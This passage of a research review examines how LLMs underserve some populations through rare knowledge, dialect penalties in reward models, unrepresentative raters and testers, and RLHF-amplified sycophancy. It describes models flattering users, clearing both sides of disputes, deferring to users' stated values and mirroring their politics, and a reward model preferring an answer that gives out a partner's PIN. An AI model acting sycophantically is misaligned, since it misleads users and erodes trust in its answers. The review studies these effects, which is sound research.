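*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews why models do badly on facts, languages and customs that seldom appear in their training data. During pretraining, the average adjustment of a model's parameters towards a fact is proportional to how often the fact appears. Between appearances of a rare fact, adjustments from more common material can also undo what the model has learned about it.

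The way models split text and choose words adds to the problem. Models process text in pieces called tokens, which developers usually choose so that the training text takes as few tokens as possible. A common English word may be a single token, while a word in a language with little online text may be split into many fragments that mean little on their own. Even if the model has learned a rare fact, the software that picks its next word often discards unlikely options, which may include the correct word.

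Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, measured how models' grasp of grammar varies with the amount of web text in a language. For each of 101 languages, they used pairs of sentences that differed in one word form, which made one sentence ungrammatical. A model was correct if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows the average accuracy of the largest model in each of six open-weight families, before and after the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The last column shows how much of the accuracy above 50% this later training removed.

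| Web text available | Number of languages | After pretraining | After later training | Lost, as a share of accuracy above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most | 7 | 97.9% | 94.5% | 7% |
| High | 38 | 93.9% | 89.9% | 9% |
| Middle | 20 | 83.2% | 79.0% | 13% |
| Little or none | 36 | 65.3% | 62.5% | 18% |

The languages with the least text lost the fewest percentage points but the largest share of what the models had learned. Some of this loss may come from the test format, because Chen and Jumelet gave the pretrained models plain text but put the same sentences into a chat format for the assistants. The group with the least text also includes ancient languages such as Gothic and Hittite, so its average is a poor guide to how models handle living languages with little text online.

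### Worse answers to less fluent English

Users can also write differently from the people who wrote the training text. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) studied whether chatbots give worse answers to people who write less fluent English. They took real requests for writing help that Chinese-speaking users had sent to chatbots, and had a language model translate them into English at different levels of proficiency. Proficiency ranged from 1 to 4 on each of five measures: content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics such as spelling and punctuation.

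The resulting dataset, FABLE, contains 190,911 versions of the requests. The researchers gave 5,000 of these to each of 34 open-weight models. Another language model rated each answer from 1 to 5, with an accurate translation of the request as a reference for what the user wanted.

Requests with more spelling and grammar mistakes did not get answers with noticeably more mistakes, so a worse answer could still look polished. But requests with weaker content, organisation or vocabulary got answers that were weaker in the same ways. A one-point fall on a measure of the request's fluency reduced the answer's estimated quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points, depending on the measure. Using a model ten times smaller reduced it by about 0.21 points. A two-point fall on the most influential measure would therefore reduce quality more than switching to the smaller model.

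Poor English may not have caused all of this. The instructions for the lowest level of content asked for ideas that were vague, off-topic or too thin to assess. Such a request leaves out information, so even a native speaker who sent it would probably get a worse answer. Human raters gave 100 of the translations an average of 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the original meaning, so most kept it fairly well. When Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of requests with similar meanings, better content, vocabulary and mechanics still went with better answers, but organisation made almost no difference and better grammar went with slightly worse answers.

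The rating model's scores had a correlation of only 0.55 with human raters' scores. The study also used machine-made English based on a single first language, and it looked only at the first answer in each conversation. It is good evidence that how people phrase a request affects the help they get, but it does not establish how large the disadvantage is for real learners of English or test whether a shortage of learners' English in the training data causes it.

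### Whose attitudes a model reflects

A mismatch can affect opinions as well as facts. Gao, Feng and Jahng (2025), in *Implicit bias in digital health*, compared answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 3 with people's answers in the World Values Survey, a large international poll. They chose 42 questions they considered relevant to public health and asked each model every question 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese. The prompts mentioned no group or country.

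For each question, they compared the spread of a model's answers, $Q$, with the spread of a group's answers, $P$:

$$\text{fit} = 1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D(Q\,\|\,M)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q),$$

where $D$ is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The fit is 1 if the two spreads are identical and 0 if they have no answers in common.

All four models fitted people with a university education better than people without one, in both languages. With English prompts, GPT-5's median fit was 0.65 for the more educated group and 0.58 for the less educated. Three of the models also fitted internet users significantly better than non-users, with medians of 0.63 and 0.58 for GPT-5 in English. The results for income were weaker, and were significant for Qwen 3 in both languages and for GPT-5 in English, but not for the other two models.

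Gao and colleagues attribute the differences to the training data, because people who are online and well educated write more of it. The results for age fit this explanation less well, since most of the models matched people aged 50 and over better than younger people, who use the internet more. The researchers suggest that books and traditional news media may cover older people's health concerns thoroughly, but they did not test this.

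The measure may also explain part of the gaps. The models gave the same answer to a question more than 80% of the time on average, and such uniform answers fit best when people mostly agree. For example, one question asked whether the government should spend more on health or cut taxes. In Chinese, Qwen 3 chose health spending every time, compared with 75% of people with low incomes and 55% with high incomes. The formula would give it a fit of 0.63 for the low-income group and 0.48 for the high-income group. This difference is larger than the gap between GPT-5's medians for education, and it favours the poorer group. A group can therefore score well because its members agree with one another, even if they wrote little of the training text.

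The paper also has a date error, since it says the researchers used the latest model versions available in May 2024, before GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came out. The education gap is the most convincing finding because it appears in every model and both languages, but someone should repeat the study before others rely on its exact figures.

### Whether larger and newer models close the gaps

Larger models usually do better for every population, but the gaps between populations do not reliably shrink. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tested Qwen 3.5 models in 11 languages as agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. The smallest model scored 8.1 percentage points higher in English than its average across the other ten languages, and the largest scored 12.7 points higher. Scores on some tasks were very low, so the gap had room to grow as the models improved.

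Larger models may improve more at handling different languages than at local knowledge. In Romanou and colleagues' test, the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 scored 5.7 points higher when the questions were in English than when they were in their original languages. For the 27-billion-parameter version, the difference was only 0.8 points. Between the same two versions, the gap between scores on widely documented facts and scores on facts from local sources grew from 14.4 to 21.6 points. These results come from one model family, and the researchers found no reliable evidence across open-weight models that size narrows the language gap.

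A model may also have learned more than it can express. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) tested 18 open-weight models on mythology. In the Llama 3 family, probes of the models' internal activity scored 0.79 for the smallest model and 0.88 for the largest, while the models' answers scored only 0.09 and 0.25. In every family, the gap was smaller for larger models but never disappeared. A high probe score does not prove hidden knowledge, because it may partly reflect information in the wording of the question, as with the probes that Garg examined.

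Some newer systems score very high on questions about particular countries, but this may be because their models were trained on those questions. One entry in Ousidhoum and colleagues' competition, which combined GPT-5.2 with a search for relevant cultural information, scored 97.8% on Ethiopia in Amharic and 100% on China in Chinese. The questions for both countries had been public since 2024, and Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that developers had trained some recent models on them. On newly collected questions about other places, the system averaged 59.5%, the same as GPT-4.1 without any help.

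Large gaps also remain on newer tests. For *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 167 volunteers wrote 6,191 original riddles about their own cultures. The researchers tested 28 versions of language models on riddles from 62 communities, each defined by a language and a country. The best model solved 79.4% overall, but none solved more than 22% of the riddles in Lumasaba, a language of Uganda, or Mongondow, a language of Indonesia. Translating riddles from five of the hardest communities into English closed only about a fifth of the gap between them and communities whose languages have plenty of text.

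These results support the view that missing cultural knowledge matters more than language, but translation can also remove a clue the solver needs. Most communities had only one or two writers, so some of the differences may reflect how hard those writers made their riddles.

### Failing a group without identifying it

Proxy use requires a cue to the user's group, but a mismatch can cause a model to fail a group without any such cue. The prompts in Gao and colleagues' study contained no information about a group, so the models could not have been responding to it. Their usual answers were closer to some people's views than to others'. The explanation for FABLE is less certain because Zhou and colleagues did not test whether the models responded only to the wording or inferred that the user was not a native speaker.

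Suppose a hospital's résumé screener undervalues Philippine licences because it learned little about them. If an auditor replaces an applicant's Filipino name with an American one, the score may not change. The auditor might conclude that the screener is fair, although it will still underrate most nurses and technicians who trained in the Philippines.

A common remedy for a mismatch is to give the model more information. When Gao and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as a Lebanese woman over 50, its fit with that group's views rose from 0.32 to 0.66. One team in Ousidhoum and colleagues' competition found that looking up relevant information improved answers about Ethiopia and Japan but sometimes worsened answers about the United Kingdom and the United States.

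Telling a model who someone is can also be risky, as Weeber and colleagues found with salary advice. The hospital can reduce this risk by describing the licence to the screener without adding anything about the applicant's background.

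## Mismatch in the people who rate and test models

After pretraining, raters choose the answers that preference tuning should favour, and testers help decide whether the model is good enough to release. Either group can differ from the people who will use the model, so a population mismatch can arise even if the training text was balanced.

### Dialect penalties in reward models

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American English, which the paper calls African American Language. The models were first tested on 1,843 requests from an existing test, mostly in standard American English, each with a better and a worse answer. A reward model gets a case right if it scores the better answer higher. The researchers then used grammar and spelling rules to convert the requests and answers into African American English, and ran the test again.

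All 17 reward models did worse on the converted text. Average accuracy fell from about 78% to 74%, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. Some of the new errors were serious. One reward model preferred an answer that declined to help when the request was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but preferred the answer "1234" when the request was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

In a second test, Mire and colleagues kept the request in African American English and compared the scores that reward models gave to answers in that dialect and in standard English. All 17 models scored the standard English answers higher, by 0.34 to 0.85 on a standardised scale where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 is large.

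Part of this penalty may be for odd spelling. The rules produced sentences such as "it is a few waz to tun off the lights", and dialect speakers who had checked the spelling rules in earlier work rated the results only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, many of them tweets. On these, six reward models scored standard English significantly higher and nine scored African American English higher. However, these texts were not answers to requests, so they are a poor match for what reward models normally score. Together, the results are better evidence that reward models score the dialect unreliably than that they always penalise it.

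The training data may be the cause. Mire and colleagues ran a dialect classifier on the public datasets behind most of these reward models. The datasets' average score for African American English was between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.39 for real examples of the dialect. But most such datasets do not record who the raters were, so it is unclear whether a different pool of raters would have prevented the problem.

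### What a penalty does to a tuned model

Mire and colleagues did not tune a language model with these reward models, so any effect on a finished chatbot is an inference. The mathematics of preference tuning gives some idea of what to expect. Developers commonly train a model to earn high rewards while staying close to its earlier behaviour. If the training works perfectly, the relative probability of two answers $a$ and $b$ to the same request $x$ becomes

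$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(a \mid x)}{P_{\text{after}}(b \mid x)} = \frac{P_{\text{before}}(a \mid x)}{P_{\text{before}}(b \mid x)} \times e^{\,(r(x,a)-r(x,b))/\beta},$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Suppose a model would answer a request in African American English 20% of the time and in standard English otherwise. If the reward for the dialect is one point lower and $\beta$ is 0.5, tuning would cut that 20% to about 3%.

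Replying in standard English does not necessarily harm a chatbot's users. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. Worse advice would be a clearer harm, and the fall in accuracy suggests that tuning could cause it. But the test that measured this fall converted both the requests and the answers into the dialect. A chatbot in training would probably write most of its answers in standard English, so the fall might be smaller.

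The formula also shows that tuning depends only on the difference between the rewards for two answers to the same request, so it ignores any bonus or penalty that applies equally to every answer. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in both dialects, each time with the same correct answer. Eight of them scored the two versions significantly differently, but the differences were at most 0.25 on the standardised scale. On average, the scores favoured standard English for problems about algorithms and African American English for logic and planning. Yang compared rewards across two versions of a request rather than between answers to the same one, so the result does not show whether these reward models would make a chatbot's answers worse. It also does not contradict the penalty that Mire and colleagues found when they changed the dialect of the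 answers.

Some finished models drift towards standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six models a passage and a choice of continuations. After a passage in African American English, Phi-4 picked the standard English continuation 59.9% of the time, while Gemma-3 picked the African American English one 63.4% of the time. Preference tuning may not be the cause, because pretraining could also produce this drift. Yang found that nine models without preference tuning were already worse at predicting text in African American English.

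### Raters who disagree with themselves

Raters do not always have a settled preference, though developers usually treat a rating as a sign of one. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the same 150 requests to a chatbot, chosen to be mostly borderline, from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible). *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used these ratings to check whether people rated consistently. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring its alarms, and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. Across three pairs of requests that the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

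Ghafouri and colleagues then sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and gave each rater a score for each theme:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{variance expected in a random set of the rater's scores}}.$$

Ghafouri and colleagues report that the more consistent half of the raters judged requests to be 13.19 points more harmful on average than the other half did. Filtering out the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests.

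That figure is probably too high. The paper's appendix describes a simulation with panels of five raters, in which a score of 50 separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Using only the more consistent raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (about 11%), and using only the less consistent raters changed it on 11 requests. Together these make 28, or 18.7%, so the published figure may combine both filters.

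It is also unclear whether the filtered ratings are better. A rater who gives every request about self-harm a 90 counts as perfectly consistent, because their scores don't vary within that theme. A more careful reader may count as inconsistent for giving a low score to a question about warning signs and a high score to one about methods. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that this kind of filtering improves a reward model.

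Recruiting a more representative pool would not remove the inconsistency, because age, race, sex, education and politics predicted almost none of it. These traits had slightly more influence on how strictly people rated. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of abuse online gave higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Raters' traits explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings, compared with 27.3% for features of the requests. If ratings had a standard deviation of 30 points, differences in traits would typically shift a person's ratings by 4 or 5 points, which could change the verdict on a borderline request but seldom on a clear one.

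*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that long exposure to distressing material at work could also change which answers raters reward. If this strain pushed a whole team in the same direction, averaging their ratings would not remove the effect. The paper proposes a test for this, which has not yet been run.

### What raters are for

Whether an unrepresentative pool of raters is a fault depends on what they are supposed to contribute. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three accounts of the raters' role. Raters may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority as representatives of the public, in which case their decision counts whether or not it is correct.

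| What raters provide | Whom to recruit | Is an unrepresentative pool a fault? |
|---|---|---|
| An extension of the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | No |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Only if the pool lacks that knowledge |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Usually |
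| Authority | A random, representative group | Yes |

OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, an early model trained with human ratings, fits the first account. Its designers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject rater applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Screening for agreement would make no sense if the raters were meant to represent the public.

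The accounts also lead to different conclusions about the dialect penalty. If raters have authority, leaving out speakers of African American English is unfair even if including them would not change any answers. If raters supply evidence about what people find offensive, leaving out a group distorts the result whenever its views differ. On the extension account, designers who want every reply in standard English have no reason to object to raters who reward it.

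Representation among raters can matter even on the extension account, although Coyne calls worries about it "simply misplaced" there. Most designers presumably want their chatbot to protect a PIN however someone asks for it. Raters who misread a dialect will fail to carry out that wish, so the designers have their own reason to recruit people who understand the dialect. Coyne allows for something like this in noting that designers may want their raters to track a standard outside the designers' own opinions.

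The accounts also disagree about whether to drop inconsistent raters. A company that wants its own judgment extended can drop them freely, but one that wants to know what the public thinks would be removing the more permissive half of its sample. If raters have authority, dropping them looks like taking away votes. Ghafouri and colleagues would reply that an answer with no preference behind it is not a vote. This is convincing for the person who rated the same exchange of hellos at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, but much less so for someone whose ratings merely vary within a theme.

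Coyne recommends having different people judge different kinds of questions. Experts could judge the dose of a medicine, a sample of the community could judge whether a phrase is offensive, and a representative panel could decide how a chatbot should handle political controversy. The company could settle matters of tone itself. This is better than asking one pool to judge whether answers are "helpful", because those raters cannot tell whose standard to apply. The separate verdicts can still conflict, and Coyne leaves open how much weight each should get, which again raises the question of whose judgment should count.

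### Testers who differ from users

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and their votes produce a widely used ranking. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) examined a random sample of 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection associated with the site. English accounted for 76.3% of the conversations, compared with an estimated 25.9% of internet users, and Chinese for 1.8%, compared with an estimated 19.4%. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian each appeared in one conversation.

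Zahra and colleagues conclude that Arena ranks models by the preferences of English-speaking early adopters, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. The collection dates from 2023 and contains conversations, not votes, so it does not show who votes today or whether speakers of other languages would rank the models differently. Many people also write to chatbots in English as a second language. Still, one Hindi conversation in 600 is far too few to measure how well a model serves Hindi speakers. If preferences do differ by language, the mix of voters could decide which model ranks first.

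What a fixed set of test questions covers depends on who writes it. Zahra and colleagues also examined SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 factual questions, and found 362 about the Global South. Of these, 117 asked when a Colombian municipality was founded, and the researchers traced them to a single contributor. A count of countries or regions would make the test look more varied than it is.

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human testers. In τ-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, one model plays a shop's assistant and another plays a customer who wants to return or change an order. The assistant succeeds if it makes exactly the right changes and gives the customer the required information. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues compared these simulated customers with real people in *Lost in Simulation* (2026), using GPT-4o as the assistant throughout. They chose 18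 tasks with simulated success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average was 50%. They recruited about 40 people for most groups, and each attempted four tasks.

Among Americans of all ages, the assistant succeeded 50.6% of the time with White speakers of standard English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American English. The gap remained significant after the researchers allowed for age, education and experience with AI. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% to 33.4%, although that group included only 22 speakers of African American English. The simulated average of 50% was therefore close to the overall rate for the White speakers but more than 10 points too high for the Black speakers.

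The table compares people aged 18 to 34. The last column shows the mean absolute gap between real and simulated success across six levels of difficulty.

| Group | Success with real users | Difference from simulated average | Average gap by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 49.2% | −0.8 | 13.0 |
| African American English | 41.0% | −9.0 | 18.9 |
| India | 46.2% | −3.8 | 18.9 |
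| Kenya | 43.5% | −6.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | −6.3 | 17.6 |

By the measure in the last column, simulated customers matched speakers of standard American English best, and speakers of African American English and Indian participants worst. In the overall average, however, India has a smaller gap than Kenya and Nigeria, because simulated customers did better than Indian participants on some tasks and worse on others, and these differences partly cancel.

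The last column is also imprecise. With about 27 attempts at each level of difficulty, chance alone would produce an average gap of around 7 points even if simulated customers matched real ones perfectly. The comparison of dialects across all ages is more reliable because it uses more people, and its average gap by difficulty was 11.7 points for standard English and 20.3 for African American English. All of these results come from one older assistant and one kind of task.

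Part of the mismatch may come from how simulated customers behave. They used polite phrases in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for real people, and asked questions roughly twice as often. The researchers also examined 45 failed conversations with each group, and blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with real people and 40% of those with simulated ones. Real customers misunderstood instructions or carried out only part of them, and an assistant tested on simulated customers gets less practice at recovering from these mistakes.

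### How the wrong test certifies a gap

Suppose a developer hires the same people to rate answers during tuning and to test the finished chatbot, and none of them knows about Philippine nursing licences. During tuning, they prefer a confident wrong answer about the licences to a hesitant correct one, so the chatbot learns to give confident wrong answers. They prefer those answers again during testing, so the chatbot's score rises, and the developer takes this as evidence that it has improved for everyone.

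Hiring ten times as many people from the same population would make the score more precise without exposing the error. Reweighting would not help either, because this crowd would record almost no errors on questions about the licence. The same problem can occur without human testers. If a developer tuned and graded a chatbot with the same reward model, and that model scored "1234" above the alternatives, the chatbot would get a good grade for giving out the PIN.

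Errors that raters and testers share can therefore go unnoticed at both stages. To find them, the developer needs someone who can independently recognise a good answer, such as a nurse who holds the licence or a customer who can say whether the right parcel arrived. Simulated customers can still be useful for cheap early tests. Seshadri and colleagues found that telling simulated customers to be less polite reduced the mismatch for some of the worst-served groups, but they needed real conversations for comparison to discover this.

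## Relational effects between a user and a model

Raters can also teach a model to agree too readily with users, even if the raters are a perfect sample of those users. The error depends on what a user has said to the model, not necessarily on who the user is.

A relational effect arises from the interaction between a user and a model. Suppose two users with the same background ask what a job should pay, and one of them has already said that $60,000 sounds about right. If the model gives that user a lower figure, the users' shared background does not explain the difference. A proxy effect, by contrast, depends on information about the person. For example, a user who mentions a mosque has given a strong hint about religion, and a model that then recommends a lower salary may be responding to that hint.

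Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, isolated this kind of effect by separately giving four models each side's account of 1,000 disputes. The disputes came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one version of a dispute, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. In the other, the mother asks whether she was wrong to go. A model that favoured teenagers or mothers would favour the same person both times, so a preference for one group cannot explain a model telling each of them that they were not in the wrong.

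DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both sides in 82.3% of disputes through its API, the interface for software developers, and in 43% through the consumer chatbot. These figures may overstate sycophancy because the models could answer only "at fault" or "not at fault", so a model that classed a dispute as nobody's fault would also have cleared both sides.

### A case that is hard to classify

Suppose a chatbot's memory contains the note "attends a Baptist church; thinks minimum wages destroy jobs". The user asks what economists have found about minimum wages, and the answer plays down the studies that found no job losses. The model may be slanting its answer to agree with an opinion the user expressed earlier, which would be a relational effect. Or it may have inferred conservative politics from churchgoing and slanted the answer to match, which would make churchgoing a proxy. *PersistBench* (2026),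 a test of chatbot memory, defines "memory-induced sycophancy" broadly enough to include both.

An investigator could edit the note to find out what causes the slant. If removing the mention of the church leaves the slant in place but removing the opinion eliminates it, the opinion caused it. The investigator could also attribute the opinion to the user's neighbour and see whether the slant changes. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park et al., 2025) cites a study in which models agreed more often with beliefs stated in the first person than in the third. This suggests that it matters whose belief it is, as well as what the belief is about.

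Even these tests leave a case that mixes proxy and relational effects. A user's own opinion reveals more about the user than a neighbour's opinion does, so a model could use it as a proxy to infer that the user is conservative. If the model then agreed with conservative views on other subjects, that agreement would be a relational effect.

### How preference tuning can amplify agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is preference tuning with a reward model, can turn a small reward for agreement into a large change in behaviour. The paper considers questions where the user holds a false belief, and divides the possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it.

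As with the dialect penalty, perfect tuning weights each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward and a smaller $\beta$ allows larger changes. Let $p$ be the share of answers that agree before tuning and $p'$ the share afterwards. If every agreeing answer has reward $r_1$ and every correcting answer has reward $r_0$, adding up the answers on each side and dividing one total by the other gives

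$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times e^{(r_1-r_0)/\beta}.$$

Suppose a model agrees 40% of the time before tuning, the reward gap is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.5. The initial odds of agreement are $0.4/0.6 \approx 0.67$. Tuning multiplies them by $e^{0.5/0.5} \approx 2.72$, which gives 1.81, so the share of agreeing answers rises to about 64%.

Raters need not be strongly biased to produce such a gap. Developers commonly turn raters' choices into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between the answers' rewards. A gap of 0.5 in favor of the agreeing answer means that raters choose it about 62% of the time.

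The size of the increase also depends on how often the model agreed before tuning. If it had agreed only 1% of the time, the same tuning would have raised the figure to 2.7%. Tuning therefore adds little agreement when the model already assigns a high probability to the right answer.

Real rewards vary within each type of answer. The multiplier is then a ratio of averages,

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{agrees}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{corrects}\big]},$$

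where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the answers the model would have given before tuning. The exponential gives extra weight to high rewards, so the side with the higher average reward does not always gain.

For example, suppose every correcting answer gets a reward of 0, four fifths of agreeing answers get 0.5, and the remaining fifth are so fawning that they get −3. The average reward for agreeing is −0.2. With very weak tuning, at $\beta = 10$, agreement falls slightly, from 40% to 39.7%. With stronger tuning, at $\beta = 0.5$, it rises to 59%, because tuning almost eliminates the fawning answers and makes the milder ones more common. A developer who checked only the average reward would have expected agreement to fall.

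These results assume that training finds the best balance between earning rewards and staying close to the earlier model, and that it can set answer probabilities separately for each request. The link from raters to rewards also assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can assign any score to any answer. The simplest version requires raters' choices to fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, but Shapira and colleagues show that a strong enough preference for agreement still produces a reward gap when the fit is imperfect. Real training only approximates these conditions, so the 64% figure is illustrative and shouldn't be used as a forecast.

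### How often rewards favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues then measured how often public reward models favour agreement. They added a wrong suggestion from the user to factual questions, or had the user challenge the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of questions, so the reward favoured the correction on most questions.

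In another experiment, a model wrote several answers to each question and the researchers kept the one with the highest reward. With more answers to choose from, the selected answer agreed with the user more often on questions where the reward favoured agreement and less often on the others, which fits the theory well. Across all the questions, a fully tuned model also agreed more often than it had before tuning, even though the average reward favoured correction on most of them. This could be because some agreeing answers earned unusually high rewards, or because tuning changed the model's answers more on questions where the reward favoured agreement.

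The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the simple case above, a penalty of 0.5 would keep the share at 40%. This would require a program to recognise such agreement during training, which is difficult because users often imply a belief without stating it. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that prevents the share from rising but did not train a model with it.

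They also suspect, but did not test, that people reward agreement more when rating answers to their own questions, because they share any mistake in the question. If so, a developer could reduce sycophancy by having other people rate the answers.

### Whose statements a model relies on

When a model gives in to a user, it may be responding to politeness, the user's confidence or the plausibility of the claim. Pan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, removed all of these. In their test, the user and the model's side of the conversation take turns assigning different values to the same symbol, such as 12 and 40, and the user then asks for its value. Neither is correct. The user has the last word in half of the conversations and the model in the other half. The score is

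$$\frac{N_{\text{user}} - N_{\text{assistant}}}{N_{\text{user}} + N_{\text{assistant}}},$$

where $N_{\text{user}}$ and $N_{\text{assistant}}$ count the answers that match each side. It runs from −1, when the model always repeats its own value, to 1, when it always repeats the user's.

Among the 52 models tested, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 scored nearly 0.8, which means that when they gave either value, they gave the user's about 90% of the time. The Claude 4 and GPT-5 models showed little or no bias. Most open-weight models trained to follow instructions relied strongly on the user, while models that had only been pretrained were close to neutral.

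To look for the cause, Pan and colleagues further trained versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Preference tuning on two public datasets raised both models' reliance on the user. Training them to imitate worked solutions and reasoning traces (written records of a model's steps towards an answer) lowered it. The two kinds of training differed in both method and data. The method alone probably does not explain the results, because the same imitation method lowered reliance only slightly when used with a dataset designed to reduce sycophancy.

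A model can score near zero without weighing the two sides sensibly. Pan and colleagues read 200 reasoning traces from two models and found that the models mostly looked for the latest value, whoever had stated it. This rule gives a score of zero because each side stated the last value equally often. In a real conversation, it could lead a model to repeat its own mistake after the user had corrected it, if the mistake appeared again later.

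The right score also depends on the job. A tutor should not adopt a pupil's wrong answer, but a program that keeps someone's shopping list should accept what that person says. Pan and colleagues shifted models in either direction with a few hundred steps of training, and the change carried over to debates about philosophy and policy.

### Personalisation and agreement

Jain and colleagues, at MIT and Penn State, studied longer and more natural exchanges. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for their ordinary requests, making an average of 90 each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, with and without each student's chat history. They adapted the conflicts from Reddit posts in which other readers had judged that the poster behaved badly. An answer counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done anything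 wrong.

Some answers came after the student's full conversation history, and others came after a memory profile, which summarized what the history revealed about the student. The table shows the share of sycophantic answers without any history and the estimated change, in percentage points, with the full history and with the profile.

| Model | No history | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
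|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The changes are less certain than they look because the statistical model had separate terms for men and for liberals, so strictly they describe the eight participants who were neither. The Llama figures are even less certain, because its answers were nonsense for 38% of the students' histories and the researchers had to exclude those histories.

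It is also unclear how much of the increase comes from the memories themselves. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and the researchers suggest that this may matter more than the information about the user. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that memory made answers more deferential to users of every background, but the prompt that supplied the memories also told the model to act as the user's friend. A developer may therefore be able to reduce flattery by changing the instruction while keeping the memory feature, although someone would need to test the two separately to confirm this.

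Some of the extra agreement had nothing to do with the user. When Jain and colleagues replaced the students' histories with artificial conversations about other things, sycophancy still rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 in GPT 4.1 Mini. Jain suggests in MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content.

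In a test of political slant, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained a possible government policy on subjects such as immigration and taxes, and the students rated how closely the explanations matched their own views on a four-point scale. Adding a student's history made no significant difference on average, but it did when the model could infer the student's politics. When the model's guess was very accurate, students rated the explanations a quarter to half a point closer to their views than when it made no guess.

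In the study, extra agreement in personal advice could arise without any information about the user, while political mirroring depended on the model inferring the user's views. Hiding users' politics from a model might therefore reduce the mirroring, but it would not stop the model from agreeing too readily.

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested nine models on advice, moral judgment and debate. Personalisation made the models' responses more emotionally aligned with users, but its effect on how independent their positions were depended on the role the model was playing. A single sycophancy score averaged across roles could hide these differences.

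### Whether bias builds up

If a chatbot remembers what a user says, prejudiced remarks might accumulate and affect how it judges other people. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, tested this with simulated users who asked 100 exam questions. In up to 30% of the questions, another model added a prejudiced story, such as a complaint about a bad experience with a member of some group. Every 20 questions, the researchers had the chatbot score people from 0 to 100 in hiring, lending and similar decisions. The people in each comparison differed only in their group.

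They measured unfairness by the standard deviation of the groups' average scores,

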